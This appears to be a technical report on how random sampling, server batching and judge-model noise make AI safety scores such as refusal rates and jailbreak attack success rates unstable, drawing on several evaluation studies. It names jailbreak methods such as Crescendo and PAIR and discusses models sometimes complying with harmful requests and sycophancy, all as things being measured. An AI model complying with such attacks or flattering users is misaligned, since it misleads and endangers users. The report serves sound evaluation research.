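# Random variation in safety scores graded by language models

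## How a language model produces a safety score, and where chance enters

Developers and outside testers usually describe the safety of a language model with percentages. They send the model, called the *target model*, a fixed list of requests, many of which ask for something harmful, and count the responses of each kind. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which a grader decides that the model complied, often after the tester has reworded the request as a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get past the model's safety training. Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so the grader is often a *judge*, which is either a second language model or a classifier built for grading.

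The target model and the model that grades it both normally choose their words by a partly random process, so a tester who runs the same measurement twice can get two different percentages for an unchanged target model. To judge how much a difference between two scores means, readers need to know where the randomness enters.

### One request, from prompt to percentage

To test a model with a request for a phishing email that imitates a bank, the tester first chooses the exact prompt. In a plain benchmark, the prompt is stored in a file and stays the same. Some jailbreak methods, though, randomly rewrite the request and try several versions, so a second run sends different prompts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, count this as a source of variation separate from the grading. The settings sent with the prompt can also change without any edit by the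 tester. Anthropic's guide *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a new default of medium for "effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The default for Claude Opus 5 was high, so a script that leaves the setting out tests the two models under different conditions.

The target model then writes its response. It may refuse, write the email, or lecture about phishing and then include half an email, and it may do something different on a second run. Some of the graded responses can also come from a model other than the one in the report's title. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs with separate safety classifiers that can decline a request, and a tester can have the service retry declined requests on another model.

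Next, the tester's software pastes the request and the response into a prompt for the judge, together with the *rubric*, the instructions that tell the judge what to look for and which labels to use. This step adds no randomness as long as the template stays the same. The judge reads the prompt and writes a *verdict* such as "harmful" or "safe", sometimes after several paragraphs of reasoning. This is the second place where sampling matters, because the same response can be labeled "harmful" on one call and "safe" on the next. A judge may also refuse to grade unpleasant material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used an "uncensored" model as judge to reduce such refusals.

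A short program, the parser, then extracts the label from the judge's text. It can fail when the judge uses unexpected wording, so the tester needs a rule for handling answers the parser can't read. Finally, the software averages the verdicts over all items. Some graders return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label, and a cutoff turns the number into a verdict. The published cutoff for a grader called JADES is 0.25, so a very small random change in a score near 0.25 can flip the verdict.

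The refusal rate and the attack success rate do not have to add up to 100%, even on the same harmful requests, because, as Mu points out, a response may avoid an explicit refusal and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Early jailbreak studies searched the start of each response for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. HarmBench, a benchmark from 2024, replaced the phrase list with a trained classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 2 13B. StrongREJECT, from the same year, can grade with either a fine-tuned scorer or a general model that follows a rubric. Under the rubric, refusals score zero and other responses are rated for how convincing and how specific they are. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are both still in use. JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, JADES and JailMeter, which also recur in recent jailbreak research, all prompt a general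 model.

A classifier's verdicts can vary by chance. Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, is a language model, and Monteuuis and colleagues found that its verdicts on the same responses varied when they raised its sampling temperature above zero.

### Temperature, seeds and pinned versions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it knows. Software turns these logits into probabilities and draws a token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula, in which token *i* has logit *y<sub>i</sub>* and *T* is the *temperature*:

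$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge can write only "harmful" or "safe" as its verdict, and the logit for "harmful" is one unit higher than the logit for "safe". At temperature 1, the judge writes "harmful" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and above 99.9% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token instead of sampling. A judge that would write "harmful" 51% of the time at temperature 1 therefore writes it every time at temperature 0, and the score no longer shows that the two verdicts were almost equally likely.

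A *seed* fixes the list of pseudo-random numbers that a computer draws from when it picks tokens. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens even at temperature 1. The probabilities may differ between runs, however, so providers don't promise identical outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who fix the seed and every other parameter. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises a best effort to repeat outputs, and the service uses a random seed by default. Microsoft's documentation for the same kind of setting in its own cloud calls some variability "not uncommon" even with the same seed, and warns that longer outputs are less repeatable.

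Testers can no longer set these controls on many newer models. Anthropic's migration guide states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error for any non-default temperature, and adds that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. The developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the setting but that it has no effect. This is arguably worse than an error, because an old evaluation script with "temperature 0" in its configuration file keeps running with no sign that the setting does nothing.

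The score also depends on which model answers. A *pinned version* is a fixed release, while an alias is a name that may point to a newer release next month. Anthropic's model list from 2025 includes both pinned versions with dated names, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and aliases ending in "latest". A name without a date can be either kind. The newer claude-opus-5 is fixed, whereas OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

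Pinning a model version fixes the model but not the system that serves it. OpenAI returns a code with each response, called the system fingerprint, that changes when the company changes its serving configuration. According to OpenAI's cookbook, this may happen a few times a year, and responses can occasionally differ even when the fingerprint and seed both match. Pinning also works only as long as the provider keeps the version available. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two releases of Google's Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

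### Why temperature zero does not make a hosted model repeatable

Even with no random draw left, the same model on a hosted service often gives different text for the same prompt because of differences in the arithmetic.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 each time and ends at 1000. If it adds in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, then rounds their total of 1008 to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of these sums for every token.

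The order changes mainly when the *batch* changes, which is the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows that this is the main cause. A common explanation is that the many processors of a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable sequence, but a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data returns exactly the same bits each time.

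*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers, *a* to *d*. If a request is alone in its batch, the program splits the sum across two processors to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If four requests arrive together, there are enough whole rows to keep both processors busy, so the program adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The results can differ in their last digits. These differences carry over into the logits, where they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, the two texts can diverge from that point on.

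The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The same full set of requests would produce the same full set of outputs, so the server is deterministic from the operator's point of view, but the variation looks like chance to a tester, who can neither see nor control the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written for users of the serving program SGLang, also names varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also change the output, and that reasoning models are affected most, because a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

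Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by asking it a thousand times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different responses. All thousand runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The remedy is to use *batch-invariant kernels*, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all thousand responses were identical.

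A fixed order slows the computation because it suits some batch sizes badly. In a test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds under default settings took 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Zhao and colleagues put the loss in serving throughput at up to 74%. Their own system, CoRun, leaves most of the fast programs unchanged and pads each batch to a constant size while the model generates text. In one comparison, this cut the time for a generation step from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for ordinary serving. CoRun's guarantee does not extend to different hardware, software versions or number formats. The widely used serving program vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that is off by default and that vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta feature. The examples there use temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, so scores can be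 repeatable above temperature zero. Repeatability requires control of the server, though, which someone who rents a judge through an API does not have.

Such differences in the text can also change the answer that a program extracts from it. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Their often-quoted figure of 70% compares a score that credits every question answered correctly in at least one run with a score that credits only those answered correctly in all ten. No two actual runs differed by that much. Answers varied less than wording. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band titles, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs for any question, yet it chose the same option every time on 95.2%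 of them. On college mathematics, it did so on only 50%. Answers were less stable when outputs were longer. When the team ran Llama-3-8B on its own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, the results repeated exactly, which fits the batching explanation.

Those models are old now, and picking option B is not the same task as calling a response harmful, but the finding about length probably still applies. A judge that reasons for three hundred tokens before writing its label has three hundred more places to go wrong than a judge that writes only the label. Ayyagari saw verdicts change for all four judges in that study, each at temperature zero and with its version fixed, but the study did not isolate the cause.

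### Flip rate

A score can stay the same while the verdicts behind it change, so repeatability has to be measured item by item. The *flip rate* is the probability that two runs of the same setup give an item different verdicts, averaged over the items. If the judge calls a response harmful with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is zero when the judge always labels the response the same way, and it peaks at one half when *p* is one half.

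Monteuuis and colleagues give a toy example in which a judge repeatedly grades the same ten responses from the same target model. The judge always labels seven of them harmful. The other three are *borderline items*, which it labels harmful half the time. The attack success rate is 70% if the judge labels all three safe and 100% if it labels all three harmful. Each of these extremes occurs in one run out of eight, while 80% and 90% each occur in three out of eight. The long-run average is 85%.

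The flip rate of this set is 15%, because seven of the ten items have a flip rate of zero and three have a rate of one half. Over the borderline items alone it would be 50%, so a published flip rate means little unless the report says which items it covers. The rate also does not translate directly into movement of the score, because one item can flip to "harmful" while another flips to "safe". Two runs of the toy set give the same percentage about 31% of the time, but the same ten verdicts only 12.5% of the time.

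### Three questions about a score

A tester can check whether a score repeats by running the identical setup again. The toy score does not repeat, but its noise is independent between runs, so the average of many runs settles near 85%.

*Does the score stay the same after a reasonable change of setup?* Suppose the tester switches to another competent judge, which labels all three borderline responses safe on every call. The score is now 70% on every run. Re-running either judge alone, however many times, would not reveal the 15-point gap between them, because the new judge shifts the verdicts in the same direction each time.

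*Is it right?* Suppose that two of the seven responses that always count as harmful are useless to an attacker, such as a phishing email that trails off into nonsense. Both judges count them as harmful, which raises the score by 20 points on every run. Only a comparison with a better standard, usually careful human labels, can expose this error. The extreme case is the old search for refusal phrases, which Mu calls fully reproducible but a weak proxy for actual compliance.

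## Grading the same responses again

To isolate variation from the judge, a tester can save the target model's responses and send each one to the judge several times. Because the prompts, responses and rubric stay the same, any change in the verdicts comes from the judge or the service that runs it. Results from several studies that did this in 2025 and 2026 range from almost no variation to verdicts as unpredictable as a coin toss. Much of the difference comes from which items the studies graded and how they measured variation.

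### A grader left at its default temperature

Japan's AI Safety Institute offers aisev, a free tool for running safety evaluations. The tool applies the institute's guides to safety evaluation and red teaming, and has been open source since September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined the code and found that it calls its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applies its default temperature of 1.0.

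With that default, items near the boundary between pass and fail received different grades in identical runs. For the least consistent items, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, the rate expected from a coin toss.

Tamba tested five sampling configurations with 690 calls to models from two providers. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still varied, even when the model could consider only the most likely token at each step. This fits the batching effects described earlier. Some newer models also don't allow users to set the temperature.

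These seven items were all borderline, so "one or two of seven" can't be read as an error rate for a whole safety test, where many responses may be plain refusals or plain compliance. If a test of 1,000 responses contained only seven such items, each equally likely to pass or fail, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.13 percentage points. Tamba does show that a real safety tool had an unnoticed random setting, and that the usual remedy leaves some randomness behind. Other testers also rely on the default temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of refusals, set no temperature for one of its two judges, which therefore ran at 1.0.

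*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found the same leftover variation in judges that compare two responses and vote for the safer one. Some of these judges changed their votes between runs even at temperature zero. The paper argues that a changed vote may be useful because it marks two responses the judge rates as about equally safe. However, this information is lost if the software runs the judge once and prints "pass". Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how much the grader's results vary between runs next to the score.

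### How many items waver, and how evenly

Measuring how common unstable items are requires regrading a whole benchmark, not just the hard cases. Ayyagari did this with three benchmarks of general answer quality. Ten candidate models answered every prompt once, and four judges each graded the saved answers ten times at temperature zero, all on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a candidate's answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks a winner or declares a tie. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. None of these benchmarks tests safety, so the rate of unstable items may be different for labels such as "harmful" and "safe".

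The table gives flip rates on the two comparison benchmarks. Its last two columns show how often two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard put different candidates in the top three or top five.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Top three changed | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
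| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 0% | 53% |

(The ranges come from exact ties at the cutoff, which can be broken either way.)

A flip rate is the share of items whose verdict ever changes between runs, multiplied by how often two runs disagree on those items. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the 5,000 comparisons, and two runs disagreed on those comparisons 39.6% of the time, which gives a flip rate of about 4.9%. Haiku's verdict changed on only about 19 of the 5,000 comparisons, but two of its runs disagreed on those 34% of the time. This rate of disagreement was between 34% and 40% for every judge on both benchmarks, so the judges differed mainly in how many items were borderline for them.

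A figure near 40% also means that most wavering items had more than one dissenting verdict. Ten runs form 45 pairs of verdicts. If nine verdicts agree and one differs, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%, while an even split gives 25 of 45, or 56%. If every split from 9–1 to 1–9 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%. Only 26% of Gemini's wavering comparisons on Arena-Hard had a single dissenting verdict.

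The share of items whose verdict ever changes depends on the number of runs. If a judge gives the minority verdict on an item 5% of the time, its verdicts on that item will all agree in about 90% of two-run tests but in only 60% of ten-run tests. Shares from a two-run study and a ten-run study therefore can't be compared directly, but flip rates can.

Haiku's flip rate is about 40 times lower than Sonnet 4.5's, but caching may explain some of the gap. Ayyagari did not turn off caching, which lets a service return a stored verdict instead of computing a new one. The true rates could all be higher, and Haiku's measured rate may be lower partly because more of its verdicts were cached. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, which could have made it either more or less stable.

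A small side test by Monteuuis and colleagues makes it more plausible that the models really differ. They asked two Claude models 20 harmless questions, repeating each question ten times at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5 gave identical text 98.5% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

Haiku is not steady at every task, though. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five judges score saved answers from a company chatbot between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, with ten runs each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 nearly eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for two GPT models. It barely helped Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at zero. These results probably differ from Ayyagari's because a judge that picks a winner has three options, whereas a completeness score can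 move by a tenth without any real change in the assessment. Anyone reporting a judge's stability should therefore name the task as well as the model.

#### What flips do to a ranking

About 5% of Gemini's verdicts changed between runs, but the top one, top three and top five candidates stayed the same in all ten runs. Over 500 or more prompts, changes in opposite directions largely canceled out. Sonnet 4.5's verdicts changed at almost the same rate on Arena-Hard, but its top three candidates differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

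Haiku changed hardly any verdicts, but its top five was unstable because two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place. They were exactly tied in three of the ten runs, so a few flips were enough to swap them. Even Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in four of ten runs on AlpacaEval, where their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%. Readers can't judge from the flip rate alone whether a ranking will hold, because the gaps between the candidates matter too. Larger differences held under all four judges. No candidate went from beating the reference model overall to losing to it, and no judge's first-place candidate changed between runs.

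#### Studies of close calls

Studies that select close comparisons report much more instability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of similarly good answers and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The average "flip rate", defined as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority verdict on the same item, was 13.6%. This report instead uses the probability that two runs disagree. If 40 verdicts go one way and 10 the other, the flip rate is 20%, while the probability of disagreement is about 33%. Ignoring ties, an average flip rate of 13.6% corresponds to a probability of disagreement between 14% and 24%.

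As with Ayyagari's judges, a minority of items accounted for most of the variation. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge was unanimous on at least eight of the 29 pairs. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers across the 50 runs. Language models often favor the answer that comes first, so some of the 13.6% is probably due to the order rather than random noise.

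In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges on MT-Bench three times each. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so Qwen 3's flip rate must have been at least 26%. *Rating Roulette* also reports Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The judges' alphas ranged from 0.265 to 0.563, well below the usual target of 0.8. Consistency also depended on the criterion. When Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 rated summaries, each judge's scores agreed well across runs for coherence but poorly for fluency.

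### When every verdict must be "harmful"

Monteuuis and colleagues studied how repeated grading affects the attack success rate itself. They ran four jailbreak methods against five open-weight models and used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. Instead of a single verdict, they proposed collecting *k* verdicts and counting a success only if all of them are "harmful". If *r<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when verdict *j* is "harmful" and 0 when it is "safe", the result for one prompt is

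$$\mathrm{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

and the attack success rate is the average over all prompts. The usual method is the special case *k* = 1. When they went from one verdict to ten, the score fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge. They concluded that scores based on a single verdict overstate attack success by that much.

If the judge labels a response harmful with probability *p*, and its verdicts are independent, all *k* verdicts are "harmful" with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. This probability shrinks as *k* grows unless *p* is exactly 0 or 1, so any noise in the judge lowers a score that requires all *k* verdicts to be "harmful". The fall in the score therefore doesn't show that the single-verdict score was wrong.

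In the earlier toy example, seven responses always count as harmful and three do so half the time. The expected score falls from 85% with one verdict to 77.5% with two, 70.9% with five and just over 70% with ten. Regrading can't show whether 85% or 70% is closer to the truth, because that depends on how many of the three borderline responses are really harmful.

The stricter rule can also make a score less accurate. Suppose that 100 responses are all harmful and that the judge recognizes each one as harmful 95% of the time. One verdict per response gives an expected score of 95%, slightly below the true 100%. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten gives about 60%. A tester who saw this 35-point fall might conclude that the single-verdict score was inflated, even though it was the better estimate.

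One could just as easily use the opposite rule and count a success if *any* of the *k* verdicts is "harmful". The toy score would then rise from 85% to almost 100% at ten verdicts, and the same reasoning would wrongly imply that single verdicts are biased downward. The average of the *k* verdicts avoids both problems because its expected value is the same for any *k*.

Monteuuis and colleagues recommend using more than five verdicts for an unbiased estimate, but adding verdicts does not make the all-*k* score settle at a natural value. At any temperature above zero, the sampling formula gives every token some probability, so *p* stays below 1. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the score drifts toward zero as *k* grows. The rule makes more sense if the target model writes a fresh response each time, because it then measures whether an attacker can rely on a jailbreak. Ten verdicts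 on one saved response only measure how consistent the judge is.

#### Inflation or a fall?

The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction states that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates single-shot ASR by up to 54 percentage points", where ASR is the attack success rate, but the results section reports a fall of up to 54 points at *k* = 10. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns.

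The 54-point change must be a fall, because Crescendo's single-verdict score was too high to rise that far. At judge temperature zero, the score was the same for every *k*, so the single-verdict score was also 86% and could rise by at most 14 points. The formula does predict a drop at *k* = 10. If the judge at temperature 1 labeled each of those successful responses harmful 90.6% of the time, all ten verdicts would be "harmful" for 37% of them, or 32% of all responses. The single-verdict score would fall only to about 78%, plus any "harmful" labels on the remaining responses. A modest amount of noise can therefore produce the whole 54-point fall.

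The scores did not vary at temperature zero, which also suggests that the team repeatedly graded one saved response. The paper mentions new responses from the target model in places, but these would probably have changed some verdicts even with a perfectly consistent judge.

The size of the experiment is less clear, because the results section refers to a set of ten prompts, while an appendix calculates the error margins as if there were 1,000. With five attack seeds per prompt, that means either 50 runs or 5,000. Nearly all the percentages in the results are even numbers, which suggests 50 runs worth two points each. With 50 runs, the 95% interval is about 74% to 93% for the score of 86%, and 21% to 46% for the score of 32%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the five runs of a prompt are not independent. The 54-point fall is too large to be due to chance, but the sizes of the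 smaller effects are uncertain. The order of the attacks was more robust, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N regardless of how many verdicts the score required.

### Averages and rankings that held

Other teams regraded their responses to check a safety benchmark or a new method, and their main results changed little. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle conversations about images in which a harmful purpose emerges gradually or is stated early and followed by innocent-sounding questions. GPT-5-mini rates the responses from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones. The team regraded identical outputs from five models three times. The standard deviations of the resulting averages ranged from about 0.003 to 0.066, and 16 of the 20 were below 0.03.

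This noise is much smaller than most of the differences between models. In conversations that stated a harmful purpose at the start, average safety scores ranged from 2.03 to 4.22. But when the harmful purpose emerged gradually, two models scored 2.50 and 2.49, a gap about as large as the noise, so these scores can't separate them.

Individual scores may have varied between runs even though the averages were stable. The benchmark uses 752 scenes, with at least one harmful conversation per scene in each of the two setups. If each conversation's score varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 752 conversations would have a standard deviation of only 0.018, which is typical of the variation in averages that Liu and colleagues observed.

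The largest value, 0.066, is harder to explain this way. It would require a standard deviation of about 1.8 per conversation, close to the maximum of 2 on a five-point scale. Something may have moved many scores in the same direction during one of the runs, but an estimate from three runs is rough, so the high value could also be due to chance.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports both item-level noise and the stability of a ranking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers to be progressively more or less sycophantic, so the order of the responses was known. A judge then scored 30 of them, ten from each extreme and ten from the neutral middle, five times at three temperatures.

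At temperature zero, the scores for a given response had an average standard deviation of 0.07. The average rose to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the true order stayed at about 0.88 throughout. The noise was again uneven across responses. Even at temperature 0.5, the median standard deviation was zero, so at least half of the responses received the same score all five times.

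This is good evidence that a noisy judge can still tell a flattering answer from a blunt one. It is weaker evidence that the judge can distinguish two models with similar levels of sycophancy, because the test compared extremes and each score in the correlation was already an average of five. Grading each response only once would give noisier scores. Lau also found that changing the temperature left the judges' average scores broadly the same, even when it changed how much individual scores varied.

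### Why the figures differ so much

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single judge could produce most of them. Imagine that a judge grades 1,000 responses and always gives the same verdict on 950 of them. On the other 50, it says "harmful" half the time. The result then depends on what the tester chooses to report:

| What the tester reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two runs on the borderline responses only | 50% |
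| Share of all responses that waver over ten runs | almost 5% |
| Flip rate over all responses | 2.5% |
| Standard deviation of the attack success rate | 0.35 points |
| Fall in the score if all ten verdicts must be "harmful" | 2.5 points |

Tamba's figures resemble the first row, and the MTMCS-Bench check resembles the fourth. A paper that reports only one of these figures could make readers think the judge is hopeless or almost noise-free.

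The number of borderline items also depends on the judge. It differed between Gemini and Haiku on the same comparisons, and it usually falls at lower temperatures. The scale determines how much each change affects the average score. On a ten-point scale, a judge can easily move from 7 to 8, but the effect is small. With two labels, a judge may change its verdict less often, but each change moves the item from one end of the scale to the other.

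Random differences in grading also average out less in a small test. With 100 responses instead of 1,000 and the same share of borderline items, the standard deviation of the score rises from 0.35 to 1.1 points.

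## Sampling the responses again

If a tester sends the same requests to the target model a second time, the responses change as well as the verdicts. This adds *response noise*, the variation in a score that comes from sampling the target model again. Unlike grading noise, response noise reflects the target model's behavior. For example, if a model writes a usable phishing email one time in ten and refuses the other nine, someone who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting the email. But when a judge labels one saved email "harmful" one time in ten, the variation comes only from the judge, because the email is the same every time.

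The two kinds of noise therefore need different treatment. Taking a majority vote over ten verdicts on one response is a reasonable way to reduce grading noise. But if one of ten sampled responses is unsafe, a majority vote across them would record the model as safe and discard the failure the tester was looking for.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, estimated failure probability by sampling 100 responses to each prompt at each temperature. The share of unsafe or otherwise failed responses was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Sampling one response per prompt would give the same averages in expectation, but less precisely, and would not show whether the failures come from a few prompts that always fail or from many that fail occasionally.

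### How often a refusal changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen measured how refusals vary when responses are sampled again. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. 491 requests came from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and 385 came from HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

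Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. The table gives this share for the five responses at each temperature and for all 20 together.

| Target model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
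| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Larsen calls these shares flip rates. They count every request whose label changed at least once, so they are higher than the probability that two runs disagree. Larsen also reports a stability index, the share of a request's responses that have its most common label. Among responses sampled at the same temperature, the index averaged 0.977 at temperature zero and 0.942 at 1.0. Together with the table, these averages imply that two runs disagree on about 4% of requests when both are at temperature zero and about 10% when both are at 1.0.

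Larsen calculated how often a single response from Llama 3.1 8B has the same label as the majority, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, 90.3% at 1.0 and 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. Using three responses instead of one raised the pooled figure to 95.1%.

The single-response figures measure the same thing as the stability index, because the chance that a randomly chosen response matches the majority is the majority's share. They also depend on counting the majority label as correct. Larsen describes the remaining 7.5% as misclassified, but if a model complies with a request in four of 20 responses, the majority label is "refusal", and a single response that complies counts as an error even though it reveals a real risk. Over a whole benchmark, one response per request gives the correct compliance rate on average, while majority labels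 would make a model that usually refuses look safer than it is.

The instability depends partly on the labels. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label when there were three options. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowers the share to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11.4%. The choice of how to merge the labels also affects the compliance rate.

The mix of requests also affects how noisy a benchmark looks. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if its most common label covered less than 80% of its responses. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with many requests for song lyrics could therefore look very noisy even if the model reliably refuses to help with weapons.

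### How much of the change came from the judge

Each judge labeled each response only once, so a changed label could come from the new response or from the judge. Larsen separated the two causes for some requests by comparing the responses generated at temperature zero. If all five responses to a request were identical byte for byte, any difference between their labels had to come from the judge.

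Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to each of 643 requests, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels for only one of those requests. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to just 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. Labels changed for 81 of Qwen 2.5's requests at temperature zero, so grading noise alone caused at least nine of those changes. The judge's default temperature of 1.0 probably contributed to this noise.

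Nine is a lower bound because the check covers only requests with five identical responses. The judge could also be inconsistent on the other 722, but there its noise can't be separated from the effects of real changes in the text. At the same rate, it would give mixed labels on about 42 of those requests even if the responses had never changed. The true number could be higher or lower, since responses that repeat exactly may be unusually easy to grade or unusual in some other way.

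The same judge was also much more consistent on Llama's responses than on Qwen 2.5's. Across all temperatures, it scored the two responses differently in 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. A tester who measures the judge's noise on one target model therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

In another comparison, Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed. For the two target models that both judges had graded, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen points out, this 9.3-point difference does not measure grading noise. Both judges can make the same mistake, so some errors remain. The filter also removes real changes in the target model's behavior, because a model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies tends to write borderline responses, which are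 the ones judges disagree about. Dropping responses also leaves fewer chances for a label to change.

### Several responses, several verdicts

A tester can separate the two sources without waiting for identical responses by sampling several responses to each prompt and grading each response several times, which is called a *nested design*. Suppose that ten runs on one prompt produce one "harmful" verdict and nine "safe" ones. The model may have complied once, or it may have written ten similar borderline responses that the judge labels harmful 10% of the time. These cases look the same with one verdict per response. If the judge grades each response five times, the first case gives one response with five "harmful" verdicts, while the second gives a few "harmful" verdicts spread over the ten responses.

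For a score based on *n* fixed prompts, with *m* responses per prompt and *r* verdicts per response, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{nmr}$$

if all the draws are independent. Here σ<sub>R</sub>² is the average variance between responses to the same prompt, and σ<sub>G</sub>² is the average variance between verdicts on the same response. Extra verdicts shrink only the second term, whereas extra responses shrink both. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a fuller version for a panel of different judges, with terms for the choice of prompts and for judges that are stricter or more lenient than the rest of the panel.

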